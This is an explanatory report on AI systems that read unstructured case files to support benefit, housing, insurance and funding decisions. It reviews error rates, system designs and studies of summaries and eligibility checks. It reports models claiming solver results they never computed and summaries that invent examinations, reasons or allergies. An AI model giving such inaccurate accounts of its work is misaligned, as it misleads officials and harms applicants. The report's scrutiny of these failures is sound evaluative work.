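# AI systems that read unstructured evidence to support allocation decisions: reliability, auditing and human oversight

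## What does it mean for an AI system to read the evidence for a decision?

Public agencies, insurers and charities decide who gets money, care, housing or protection. Much of their evidence is unstructured text, such as letters, interview transcripts, clinical notes, scanned bills and free-text answers on forms. Some now give this text to a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A person receives the model's written response and makes the decision.

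Suppose a housing office has 1,000 applications for 300 places. Each applicant's file is 60 pages long, made up of a form, a landlord's reference, medical letters and notes of an interview with a caseworker. At two minutes a page, one official would need 2,000 hours, more than a working year, to read all 60,000 pages once. The office is thinking of buying a system that would process each file and give its officials something shorter.

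The letters, notes and scans are *unstructured evidence*, meaning material with no fixed fields. The *case file* is everything the office holds on one applicant. The *decision module* is the part of the system in which a learned model takes in the case file and returns facts, a summary, a score or a recommendation. An *official* is whoever decides the case, such as a caseworker, adjudicator, claims examiner or grant officer, and *decision support* is the official's use of the module's output. The resulting *allocation* is a decision about who receives a limited resource, such as a housing place, or a conditional one, such as unemployment benefit, which goes to everyone who meets the rules.

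The module "reads" a file only in the sense that it takes in the text and produces an output that depends on it. The housing office can use the module without settling whether it understands the text, but the office needs to know how often the output is right.

### From fixed fields to free text

Agencies scored applicants by computer long before language models. The older kind of tool works on fixed fields, the boxes on a form that hold a number or a tick. The housing office might have used a formula like this one:

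priority = 4 × (children under five) + 2 × (months without a settled home) + 10 × (medical need: 1 or 0)

Someone picks the weights, or a statistical program fits them to past cases. A family with two small children, three months in a hostel and a medical need scores 8 + 6 + 10 = 24. The medical letters affect the score only through the last term, after a caseworker has read them and entered a 1 for medical need. If a letter explains that the applicant lives on the third floor and cannot climb stairs, the formula cannot take that detail into account.

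With a language model, an official can write an instruction in plain words, such as "list everything in the file about stairs, lifts or mobility", and run it on all 1,000 files, even if nobody thought to include a box for this when designing the form. Earlier text-processing software could do some of this, but developers usually had to train it separately for each question on labelled examples.

Free text often contains the information that decides a case. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, describe a typical problem in US unemployment insurance, which pays people who lost a job through no fault of their own. A claimant who quit mentions in passing that the workplace was short-staffed and unsafe. The adjudicator then has to find out whether those concerns meet the legal test, which a tick-box can't settle. Colorado's records on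 claims filed since January 2022 cover more than 3.3 million job separations and over 486 million items of fact-finding, some in fixed fields and some in free text, or nearly 150 items per separation.

When a language model replaces a formula, applicants can no longer check the result by redoing the sum from a printed sheet. But the older tools were not necessarily safe. In 2013, Michigan's labour department introduced an automated system to detect fraudulent unemployment claims. Magesh and colleagues report that it falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines as high as $100,000. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) puts the accusations at nearly 40,000 and the error rate at 93 per cent. The paper sorts American states' experiments with AI in benefits into three waves: fraud detection, then chatbots that answer the public's questions, then help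 with deciding cases.

### Five uses, from finding a page to proposing an answer

A module can leave almost the whole judgement to the official, or almost none of it.

| Use | What the housing official gets | What the official no longer works out from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | The physiotherapist's letter, from page 41 of the file | Where to look first |
| Extracting facts | "Two children; third floor, no lift; £600 rent arrears" | Which statements count as facts, and whose version to use |
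| Summarising | One page in place of 60 | What matters enough to mention |
| Scoring or ranking | Place 312 in a list of 1,000 | How this household's need weighs against everyone else's |
| Recommending | "Refuse: no priority need shown" | The answer, unless the official overturns it |

Real systems fall at different points on this scale, and some don't fit neatly at any one point. The US Patent and Trademark Office uses AI prototypes to search for documents describing earlier inventions that would defeat a claim to novelty. The UK Home Office has tried a tool that summarises asylum interviews. The tool that Magesh and colleagues built and tested with Colorado's unemployment adjudicators picks out matters to follow up, such as points on which claimant and employer disagree, and then drafts questions for them. This is partly extraction, but the output is used to gather more evidence, which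 the table leaves out.

The outputs in the lower rows decide more of the outcome, though the row alone does not determine how much. If there are 300 places to give, ranking someone 312th is very nearly a refusal, even if nobody calls it one.

Summarising can change a decision, though officials may well treat it as clerical help. Suppose an applicant's file has a landlord's letter on page 12 about £600 of arrears and a physiotherapist's letter on page 41 saying that she cannot climb stairs. The summary mentions the arrears but leaves out the physiotherapist's letter. The official has full authority to approve the application but, having read only the summary, sees a debt and no particular need, and refuses it.

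The official could not have noticed the gap from the summary alone. An official can look up a false statement, but the only sure way to find a missing fact is to read all 60 pages, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Wording also matters, though less, because "says she cannot climb stairs" and "cannot climb stairs" can lead to different decisions.

Officials can also misjudge the output they do see. Automation bias is accepting a wrong machine suggestion when one would have avoided the error unaided. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring a correct suggestion.

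### Why agencies want these tools

Delay is the most pressing reason. Magesh and colleagues point out that US government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, and that people wait a long time for decisions. As of 2017, injured veterans who appealed a decision on disability benefits waited five to seven years on average, and an estimated 7 per cent of them died while waiting. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment insurance payments that states made on time fell from 90 to 52 per cent. Ho and colleagues report that claims rose to as much as 33 times their normal volume. One state estimated that it needed at least three times its existing staff, but it increased its staff by only 42 per cent between 2020 and 2021. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants waited over a month for their money.

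Adjudicators also have a lot to read and know. One in California still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years. Colorado's code on labour and employment alone runs to nearly 400,000 words. Finding out why someone left a job can take weeks of back-and-forth questions. Researchers who shadowed Colorado's adjudicators found many of them copying questions from private collections, often kept in a spreadsheet, that they had built up over years.

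The last reason is luck. Magesh and colleagues call a system "benefits roulette" when the result may depend more on who gets the file than on what is in it. In the housing office, two families with the same needs could get different decisions because one file went to a lenient official and the other to a strict one.

The delays do harm, so a tool that cut reading time without adding mistakes would be valuable. But Ho and colleagues trace much of the trouble to short staffing and to technology from the 1970s, and an agency could fix both without a language model. As a caution, they also quote a state agency's claim that its system "taught itself" the eligibility rules and cleared a massive backlog within a month. This is evidence of speed only, since the state could have cleared the backlog just as fast by deciding the cases badly. Applying one module to all 1,000 files might reduce the roulette,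 provided the officials go along with it. But the module might also repeat the same mistake in every file, whereas ten officials would have made different mistakes.

### How often people get it wrong

We can't judge any of this without knowing how well officials do without AI, and good figures are surprisingly scarce. Magesh and colleagues put error rates in the US Department of Labor's workers' compensation system at 20 to 40 per cent, and say that 44 per cent of denials of SNAP benefits (food assistance, once called food stamps) are incorrect. Both figures trace back to official reviews, but neither review measured quite what Magesh and colleagues describe.

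The source cited for the workers' compensation figure is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress. The citation has the wrong report number, but the title matches GAO's *Federal Workers' Compensation* (2008), on the programme for injured federal employees. The range most likely comes from its account of internal reviews of six district offices in fiscal year 2006. The programme tolerated errors in up to 20 per cent of the payments reviewers checked. Five of the six offices exceeded that limit, and one reached 43 per cent.

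These were payment errors. In three of the offices, nearly all were miscalculated amounts. In another, almost all were files with too little documentation to show whether the amount was right. Reviewers also counted a correct payment as an error if nobody had properly certified it. These rates reflect mistakes in sums and paperwork, so they are little guide to how often examiners refused people who qualified. The figures are also twenty years old, and the Department of Labor disputed many of the report's findings. The department's own estimate of improper payments in the same programme and year was 0.04 per cent, based on a check of 102 payments that found one overpayment, of $228. GAO thought this estimate might well be too low, because the method could not detect claimants who had returned to work without reporting it. The same programme could therefore report an error rate of 0.04 per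 cent or more than 20 per cent, depending on what reviewers counted.

An earlier report, GAO's *Office of Workers' Compensation Programs* (2002), gives a figure more closely related to eligibility. It found that one in four appealed decisions was overturned or sent back to the district office because of problems or questions with the original decision. But people appeal the decisions they think are wrong, so the rate for all decisions could be very different.

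The SNAP figure is newer and easier to identify. It is the "case and procedural error rate" for fiscal year 2022. The US Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service, which oversees the programme, publishes this rate for households that a state has refused, suspended or cut off. A case counts as an error if the decision was wrong, the notice to the household was unclear or late, or the state did not follow the proper procedure. New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* (2024) explains that an unclear notice puts a case in error even when the denial was correct.

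The overall error rate for the following year, fiscal 2023, was 44.5 per cent, but the USDA Food and Nutrition Service also reported separately on the action itself, which was accurate in 81 per cent of cases, inaccurate in 17 per cent and "insufficient" in the other 2 per cent. Reviewers therefore found about one decision in six to be wrong, well below the overall rate. Ho and colleagues, all four of whom also worked on the 2026 paper, had put it more carefully in 2025, writing that nearly half of denials were improper or came without adequate notice.

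The combined rate has worsened from 23 per cent in fiscal year 2016 to 34 per cent in 2019 and about 44 per cent since 2022. The latest figures, in a table from the North Carolina health department's (NCDHHS) *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, are 43.81 per cent nationally and 82.30 per cent in Georgia for 2024. A badly worded standard letter could account for a good part of a rate like Georgia's.

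The error measure for households that do receive SNAP gives lower numbers. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Quality Control Annual Report Fiscal Year 2023* (2025) puts the payment error rate at 11.68 per cent, and USDA (2026) gives 10.62 per cent for fiscal year 2025. The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together and is a share of dollars, not of cases. The American Public Human Services Association's briefing *What to Know About the SNAP PER* explains that the rate includes mistakes by clients as well as by agencies and leaves out denials.

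The 17 per cent is therefore the most useful of these numbers as a baseline, although "wrong" here means that a human reviewer judged the decision wrong. It also transfers poorly from one kind of allocation to another. SNAP has no fixed number of places, so a wrongful denial there takes nothing from the next applicant. The housing office has exactly 300 places. If its officials got 17 per cent of their 700 refusals wrong, they turned away 119 households that should have had a place and housed 119 others instead, which means about four in ten places went to the wrong household.

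## How does a case file become a recommendation?

The housing office's module would probably process the 60 pages in several steps, because many such systems are chains of smaller programs. Each program passes on less information than it received. We can see where facts are lost by following the file that contains the landlord's letter about arrears and, on page 41, the physiotherapist's letter about stairs.

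### One file, stage by stage

The physiotherapist's letter arrives as a photocopy, so the computer starts with only an image. Text-recognition software converts the image into characters, and speech-recognition software turns the recorded interview into a transcript. Both can lose information, such as a note in the margin or a long pause before an answer, and both make mistakes. If the software turns "can not climb stairs" into "can now climb stairs", the sentence still makes sense, so nobody will notice the error without opening the image.

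The same thing can happen to the rules. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), which reports experiments by Georgetown University researchers, describes scanned pages in California's manual for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Someone had crossed out revoked policy in pen. Software that copied the printed text but missed the pen marks would treat the revoked policy as current.

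A document the system cannot read at all is less dangerous, because the system can report the failure. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*, describe a Portuguese system that checks claims for energy-saving home improvements. About 10 per cent of the documents came in file types it could not handle, and it notified the reviewer to check each of these by hand.

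Next, the software splits the text into passages, because models can process only a limited amount of text at once and tend to miss details in long inputs. A split might fall in the middle of the physiotherapist's letter, with "she cannot climb stairs" in one passage and "I expect this to last until March" in the next. Both passages are accurate, but anyone who reads only the first will think the problem is permanent.

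Retrieval then determines which passages reach the model. The usual method converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software does the same with the question and fetches the closest matches from the case file and the rulebook, and the model receives only those. Fetching more passages makes it more likely that the right one is included, but also makes it harder for the model to pick out the right one.

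In one of Digital Government Hub's experiments, researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, access to Georgia's SNAP manual and asked for the eligibility criteria. The answer began with an age range of 53 to 59, then listed fitness for work and enrolment in a work programme. The software had probably retrieved a passage about one small group, which the model treated as the rule for everyone. An applicant might miss this error, though an experienced caseworker would spot it at once. Across 228 answers drawn from official manuals, average accuracy was above 4 out of 5 for every state and programme, but average completeness was always below 3.2.

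Extraction puts the retrieved text into named fields, such as "floor: 3", "lift: no" and "arrears: £600". These fields don't record who said something, how sure they were or whether anyone disputed it. If the landlord claims £600 and the applicant says she paid it, "arrears: £600" records only the landlord's claim. A field also needs a way to be empty, or the model may fill it with a guess. The Portuguese developers told the model to return "None" for anything missing from a document. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes another safeguard. Each field has a closed list of permitted values, and the program rejects anything else and names the field at fault. This would catch "floor: upstairs" but not "floor: 2" when the right answer is 3.

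If the system also writes a summary, it selects from the evidence again and may leave out the physiotherapist's letter entirely. In the judgement stage, the system compares what remains with the rules and returns a score or recommendation. A reader who sees "Refuse" cannot tell whether the applicant fell short by one point or by twenty unless the designer also displays the score.

In the last step, the official sees the system's output on a screen. The Portuguese system labels each item either "Manual Check" or "No Verification Needed". The second label saves time because the reviewer moves on without checking the item, so reviewers are least likely to find errors there. Linking each field to its page in the file would at least let the housing official open page 41, but only if the system had recorded the stairs in a field.

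### Three ways to divide the work

In the simplest design, the model receives the file and the rules and returns a decision. The official can check that decision only by working through the case again. The model can write out its reasons, but they may not describe how it reached the answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models and real contract clauses. Each model had to translate the clauses into logic and then classify them by running a solver, a program that works out what follows from a set of statements. All five sometimes reported results that contradicted the real solver's output, without having carried out the logic.

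A second design uses the model to extract facts and ordinary code to apply the rules. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) sketches a version for small claims, in which the model extracts names, amounts and dates, and the code applies rules such as time limits. The code lists every rule it used, in order, with the facts that went into each. In the housing office, an official could look at "medical need: 0", open page 41 and find the mistake without repeating the rest of the work. Lawyers could check the rules once for all 1,000 files.

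The best direct comparison comes from tax. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave models 100 invented cases and asked how much tax the person in each case owed. They counted an answer as right only if it matched the correct amount to the nearest dollar. When a program failed to run or took more than ten seconds, they counted it as an abstention, meaning the case would go to a person.

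| Who does what | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model works out the tax itself | GPT-4.1 | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| | GPT-5 | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| Model writes both the rules and the facts as code | GPT-4.1 | 39 | 31 | 30 |
| | GPT-5 | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| People write the rules as code, model adds the facts | GPT-4.1 | 87 | 8 | 5 |
| | GPT-5 | 86 | 9 | 5 |

With hand-written rules, the older GPT-4.1 did as well as GPT-5 and made far fewer errors than GPT-5 did working alone. But DeepSeek-R1 fell from 74 right answers to 40, mostly because it abstained on 44 cases. The test also favoured coded rules, because its designers had removed ambiguity from the statutes and each model received five similar cases with solutions. Even so, eight or nine programs ran without trouble and gave the wrong tax, so an orderly list of rules and facts doesn't guarantee that the facts are right.

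Newer models may have closed part of the gap. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested some of them on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "required unless B, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. Simpson and colleagues reran the seven failed cases ten times each, and all 70 answers were wrong. A month later, the model under the same name got most of those seven cases right, although no change had been announced.

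They work for Aethis, which sells a rules engine, and the engine's perfect score on these cases shows only that it follows the rules its makers encoded. But the drift matters whoever reports it. Coded rules stay the same until someone edits them, whereas an agency that tested the model in March was using something different by April, and the next change could just as well have been for the worse.

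In the third design, the model prepares material and leaves the judgement to the official, as with the Colorado tool that drafts questions for unemployment adjudicators. An adjudicator can spot and dismiss a useless question in a few seconds, but it is much harder to notice that the tool has omitted a question it should have included. Omissions from summaries are also hard to notice.

### Where "good cause" defeats the code

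Unemployment law often lets someone who quit a job claim benefits if she had good cause. A programmer can write this in one line:

if quit = yes and good_cause = yes, then eligible

The line works, but someone still has to fill in "good_cause". If the model does so from a claimant's remark that the workplace was short-staffed and unsafe, it has made the main judgement in the case during extraction. The adjudicator then sees that judgement on the screen beside the claimant's start date, as though both were facts. The system now follows the second design on paper but the first in practice. The housing formula's "medical need: 1 or 0" has the same problem if a model fills it in.

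One remedy is to break good cause into smaller fields, such as whether the danger was real, whether the claimant complained and whether the employer had time to fix it. This works for the reasons the drafters thought of, but eventually someone will quit for a reason that is not on the list. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) argues for putting statutes into logic but accepts that judges still need discretion when concepts are vague, principles compete or nobody foresaw the facts.

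People also disagree about when a text settles a question. Wang and colleagues had two annotators with training in formal reasoning label whether a contract clause proved a statement, contradicted it or left it open. The annotators agreed 81 per cent of the time, and most of their disagreements were about whether the clause said enough. Models that judged directly tended to supply missing assumptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated an open question as proved in 20 per cent of all examples, compared with 4 per cent when a real solver worked from the model's translation.

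The solver was more accurate overall than direct judgement for Claude (75 against 63 per cent) but less accurate for the other four models, largely because they translated the clauses badly. For an agency, though, "the file does not settle this" can be the most useful output, because it shows the official which cases need her judgement. Code should return it whenever good cause is in dispute.

### Can a model write the rules as well?

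Hand-coding a benefits manual takes a lot of work. California's SNAP manual is 1,395 pages long. If a model could produce the code, many more agencies could adopt the second design, but the middle rows of the tax table and the Georgetown experiments are reasons for caution.

In one of these, the researchers asked GPT-4o to fill in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. They had to write the template by hand, because without one the output changed with the wording of the request. From its training alone, the model got none of the income or asset limits right, though it did well on rules that are the same across the country. Once it could retrieve passages from the state manuals, it filled in nearly every category perfectly. One exception was how long a Georgia household stays certified before it must reapply. The model gave a value for this even though the relevant page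 was missing from the collection.

In the next experiment, the researchers asked for a working program to determine only whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. They supplied the right policy text and tried three kinds of instruction. A short request produced a program that never collected the applicant's school status and could crash when it looked for it. A detailed request in eight steps gave the best result, but the logic was still only partly correct.

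The third approach, which split the job into a summary, an outline of the logic and then the code, produced a program that would not run. The summary left out exemptions for people aged 51 to 59 who are unfit for work or care for a child under six. The outline then exempted every carer, regardless of who they cared for. The code had the same gaps, and it failed because an entry for "head of household" was missing. Nobody checked the output of one step before passing it to the next.

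This was a single task with a model that is now two years old, and the team had no test cases written by policy experts. Newer models may well write better programs, but vague policy will still be difficult. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports closer agreement with human-written rules but warns that ambiguous language can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

The crash is the least worrying of the errors in Georgia because everyone would notice it, while a program that exempts every carer could run for years unnoticed. A mistake in coded rules affects every file it applies to, but the agency can find it by testing the program on cases with known answers before using it on real applicants, and needs to fix it only once.

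### The Portuguese funding system

Marques and colleagues built systems based on GPT-4o for two programmes. The first programme helps small companies expand abroad, and its applications run to more than 50 pages. Experienced evaluators chose which sections the model should receive for each of six tasks, including a summary, a report on inconsistencies and a preliminary score. This avoids the hazards of automatic retrieval because anyone can see which sections the model used. But facts in unexpected sections, past applications or outside databases still won't reach the model.

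The home-improvement programme uses AI for a task closer to bookkeeping, checking applicants' forms against their documents. It received about 80,000 applications, each with eleven documents and more than 80 items for reviewers to check. The software converts the applicant's form into labelled fields, and GPT-4o extracts the matching details from invoices and certificates. Further model calls and ordinary code then compare the two. If an applicant claims €1,323 and the invoice shows €1,254, a reviewer checks the item manually. The software processed all the applications in under three weeks, though reviewers still had to make the decisions.

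Marques and colleagues report that average evaluation time per application fell by over 20 per cent. They also describe this as a 20.1 per cent rise in productivity, but reviewers who handle 20.1 per cent more applications an hour spend about 17 per cent less time on each. Either saving would be valuable in a programme with a long queue.

The figure compares the periods before and after the tool arrived, but there was no control group of reviewers working without it over the same months. Evaluation was already under way when the tool arrived, so reviewers may have become faster through practice, or the later applications may have been easier. The figure is also an average, and reviewers' experiences varied. Some of the more experienced reviewers estimated savings of up to 40 per cent, while others struggled with the tool or stopped trusting it after small errors.

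Above all, evaluation time does not measure whether the right people got the money. Appeals fell from 25.8 to 20.4 per cent of applicants, which is encouraging. But this is another before-and-after comparison, and appeals do not reveal payments to people who should not have received them.

The developers tested the output itself on roughly 7,000 fields from 200 applications. They found 88 per cent correct, 5 per cent with minor errors such as misspellings, 3 per cent flagged for no good reason and 4 per cent that the model could not read properly. The share where the model missed a real discrepancy, the error that matters most for wrongful payments, rounded to zero.

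The results from the business programme are harder to interpret. The developers measured how closely the model's summaries matched the reviewers' own, on a scale where 1 means a near-perfect match. The score was 0.77 on 50 old applications that reviewers had summarised unaided, and 0.99 on 11 new ones that they summarised with the tool. Marques and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool helps to standardise evaluation. A simpler explanation is that reviewers kept the model's text almost unchanged. Perhaps the text was good enough to keep, but the score can't show that because the reviewers had already seen the model's output.

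A separate test used 764 past applications that reviewers had handled without AI. The model had to pick out eligible activities and label them as marketing or organisational. It agreed with the companies' own labels 90 per cent of the time but with the reviewers' labels only 70 per cent of the time, which suggests that it largely accepted what the companies wrote about themselves.

### How small errors add up

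An accuracy figure for single fields tells an agency surprisingly little about whole files. Suppose the housing decision depends on 12 facts, and the module reads each one correctly 97 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one fact makes a mistake about another no more or less likely, the chance of getting all 12 right is

0.97 × 0.97 × … × 0.97 (12 times) = 0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

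So about 69 per cent of files are fully correct, and around 306 of the 1,000 applicants have at least one wrong fact on record. The same calculation applies to an official who reads files by hand, so the module is less accurate than officials only if they get more than 97 per cent of facts right.

Errors are rarely independent, though. For example, one blurred letter can make several facts wrong. If four of the 12 facts come from the same letter and are always right or wrong together, there are only nine separate chances of error, and 0.97⁹, or 76 per cent, of files are fully correct. With the same accuracy per fact, that share can be anywhere from 64 to 97 per cent. It is highest when all the errors fall in the same 3 per cent of files, and lowest when no file has more than one error, so that 12 × 3 = 36 per cent of files have a mistake.

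In the Portuguese test, 4 per cent of 7,000 fields were misread, which is 280 errors. The test covered 200 applications with about 35 fields each. The errors could all come from eight completely unreadable applications, which a reviewer would spot immediately, or they could be spread across all 200.

Correlated errors also weaken double-checking. Jurayj and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 twice on each tax case, with the rules already coded, and accepted an answer only when both runs agreed. Wrong answers fell from eight to five. If the two runs had made unrelated mistakes, they would hardly ever have produced the same wrong dollar amount.

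Many errors do not change the outcome. With a cut-off of 20, the family that scored 24 points under the housing formula would still get a place if the module read three months in a hostel as two, because the score would drop only to 22. If the module missed the medical need, the score would drop to 14 and the family would be refused. When only three of the 12 facts can change the result, the chance of getting all three right is 0.97³, or 91 per cent. About 9 per cent of files then have an error that could change the result, compared with 31 per cent that have an error of any kind.

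But that assumes the module reads the decisive facts as accurately as the rest. They may be the hardest to read, because they are often in letters and interview notes, while dates of birth and addresses have their own boxes. Suppose the module reads nine easy facts correctly 99 per cent of the time and the three decisive ones 91 per cent of the time. The average is still 97 per cent, but the chance of getting all three decisive facts right is now 0.91³, or 75 per cent, so about a quarter of the files contain an error that could lead to someone being denied a home.

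## What goes wrong when a model reads a file?

Errors in a file take different forms, and officials will notice some far more easily than others. Many of the clearest recent examples come from AI scribes, products that listen to a medical consultation and write the doctor's note. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes and checked the resulting 565 notes. Notes like these end up in benefit and insurance files, so a scribe's mistake can reach the housing office inside a medical letter before the office's own module has processed anything.

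### Misheard, missing and made up

Recognition errors, like "can now" for "can not", also affect the names of medicines. One scribe wrote cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet, where the doctor had prescribed Cetraben, a skin cream. Handwriting probably causes more of these errors, but the studies of summaries described below used typed or spoken records, so they give no error rate for handwriting.

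An omission can be as small as one short sentence. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient to stay off work until the problem was sorted out, but the plan in the note left this out. For someone claiming sickness benefit, that may be the most important thing the doctor said. But the AI models that Fox and colleagues used as reviewers rated only 3 of the 16 findings in this group as highly important. A benefits examiner would surely rate them higher, so a summary good enough for a hospital may still serve a benefits office poorly.

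Fabrications often look like routine paperwork. Two of the scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had physically examined the patient. In one call, the doctor said that an examination would normally come next but was impossible, but the note still described the rash under "physical examination". Models also invent reasons. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025) describes an AI summary that attributed a higher dose of diabetes medicine to "worsening control". According to the record, the dose went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one. An examiner could easily take the invented reason as evidence that a disability was getting worse.

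Gap-filling also produces a false statement, but it happens when the file lacks the information and the model should say so. A patient with chest pain answered a question about allergies, but the answer was inaudible in the recording. The note still recorded a definite aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

A model can also identify the right topic but reverse what was said about it. One patient reported inflamed knees and the examination found swelling and redness, but the note recorded that the patient denied both. Models can get dates wrong too. When a patient said the pain had started "yesterday", one AI scribe wrote a calendar date, apparently worked out from the day of the test. In a benefits file, a wrong date can put a valid claim outside the deadline.

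The last problem is that models merge documents that disagree. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected doctors' comments on AI summaries of patients' records. One doctor noticed that a cardiologist had called a patient's narrowed heart valve "severe" while the summary called it moderate. The cardiologist's note also discussed earlier scans, which the summary did not mention. Kahl and colleagues classed this as a hallucination, or fabrication, but the model may have taken "moderate" from one of the older results. A better summary would have given both gradings with their dates. The same can happen within one conversation. When a doctor proposed a thumb splint but immediately changed to a wrist brace, two of the scribes recorded the splint as applied.

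### When the file does not settle the case

*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) is a careful test of gap-filling. South Korea's national health insurance reviews claims after treatment and refuses to pay for drugs given outside its rules. The researchers worked from the official guideline of 1 February 2026, which lists 74 drug regimens for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer, and invented three patients for each regimen, making 222 cases.

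For example, the insurance pays for topotecan alone as a treatment for cervical cancer only if the cancer has come back and this is the second line of treatment. A patient who meets both conditions is eligible, and one receiving topotecan as the first line is ineligible. If the file says that the cancer has come back but omits the line of treatment, the case is "undeterminable", because nothing in the file rules the patient out, but it doesn't show that she meets both conditions. Each ineligible or undeterminable case had only one or two conditions unmet or missing from the file. Three cancer specialists checked the answers, and then a nurse who reviews claims professionally checked them independently. She agreed with the specialists on 211 of the 222 cases, and they settled the rest by discussion.

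Six models received the guideline as a PDF, the patient's facts and a definition of each of the three answers. Each model judged every case three times, and the majority answer counted. Overall accuracy ran from 78 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 89 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models got 93 to 99 per cent of the eligible cases right and 86 to 97 per cent of the ineligible ones. On the 74 undeterminable cases they did much worse:

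| Model | Answered "undeterminable" (right) | Answered "eligible" | Answered "ineligible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52 | 21 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 31 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41 | 33 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 41 | 31 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39 | 35 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33 | 37 | 4 |

The six models made 235 errors. Seo and colleagues classed 196 of them as gap-filling, and in 188 of those the model approved the claim. In Korea the hospital pays for such a mistake, at roughly $2,200 to $4,400 per cycle of treatment, whereas in the housing office other applicants would lose out. If 100 of the 1,000 files lacked a decisive fact, the module would approve 42 of them and refuse 2 at the benchmark's average rate, so 14 per cent of the 300 places could go to households whose need nobody had established.

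The gap-filling occurred mostly in two parts of the guideline, its headings and its footnotes. The same regimen can appear under several headings, one for each purpose of treatment, with different conditions under each, and models often failed to account for the heading. They also missed conditions in footnotes. Most of the models consistently missed a footnote that restricts a group of immunotherapy drugs to hospitals with qualified specialist staff.

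This makes "gap-filling" a slightly misleading name for some of these errors. Seo and colleagues assigned the label by comparing the model's answer with the right answer, so it covers two different mistakes. A model may detect that a fact is missing and assume it, or it may miss the rule that requires the fact, in which case it has no gap to fill. Coding the rules by hand would help with the second mistake, because the program would always require the hospital's status. The first mistake would remain as long as a model supplied the facts.

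Results were worst for uterine cancer, where the models recognised only 17 per cent of undeterminable cases, compared with 64 per cent for ovarian and 79 per cent for cervical cancer. Seo and colleagues connect this to the complexity of the rules, since some uterine regimens have as many as 11 conditions. But uterine and ovarian regimens both average 4.5 conditions, so the number of conditions can't be the whole explanation. There were only 17 uterine regimens, so a single heading or footnote that applied to several of them could account for much of the difference.

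Seo and colleagues then tried three changes. One was to convert the PDF to structured text, and all six models got worse. The drop was statistically significant only for the two Claude models, which each fell by more than 10 percentage points. The PDF's layout had apparently shown which conditions belonged to which regimen, and the conversion lost some of that information. Many systems convert their rulebooks in the same way before retrieval, so an agency should compare answers from the original and converted versions.

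Allowing web search made no significant difference, but the models searched in at most 3.2 per cent of cases, so this is weak evidence about whether searching would help. The third change, an instruction that explained the guideline's levels and told the model to verify each condition in turn, also made no significant difference.

The benchmark was probably easier for the models than real office work in one respect, because it presented the patients' facts in tidy fields. It tested how well models read the rules, and reading a real case file would introduce further errors. It was stricter in another respect, because it counted a record that lists no earlier treatment as missing evidence, whereas a doctor might reasonably assume there was none. Nobody gave the same cases to working reviewers under the same conditions, so we don't know how often people would also make assumptions about missing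 facts.

### How much summaries leave out and invent

Studies of summaries count errors in different units. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) measured the share of summaries with at least one error. Asgari and colleagues (2025, as described in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 2026) counted individual sentences. In 2024, Kahl and colleagues counted the comments that ten doctors chose to make. For *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), Park, Chen and Dettmers wrote records for invented patients, so they had a list of the key findings each summary should contain.

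| Records | Model | Omission | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 emergency visits | GPT-4 | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries |
| Clinical notes, 12,999 sentences | 18 set-ups | 3.45% of sentences | 1.47% of sentences |
| 147 summaries of patients' records | GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 46 comments | 5 comments |
| 200 invented patients | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% of key findings | 0.1% |
| | Gemini 3.1 | 50% of key findings | 0.2% |
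| | GPT-5.3 | 51% of key findings | 0.4% |

Fabrication seems to have become rarer, but by less than the table suggests. If a summary makes 20 statements and each has a 2.7 per cent chance of being invented, the chance of at least one invention is 1 − 0.973²⁰, or 42 per cent. So although 42 per cent of GPT-4's summaries contained an invention, fewer than 3 per cent of its statements may have been invented. All ten models Park and colleagues tested had fabrication rates under 1 per cent on whole-patient summaries. But Asgari and colleagues judged that 44 per cent of the fabrications they found could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

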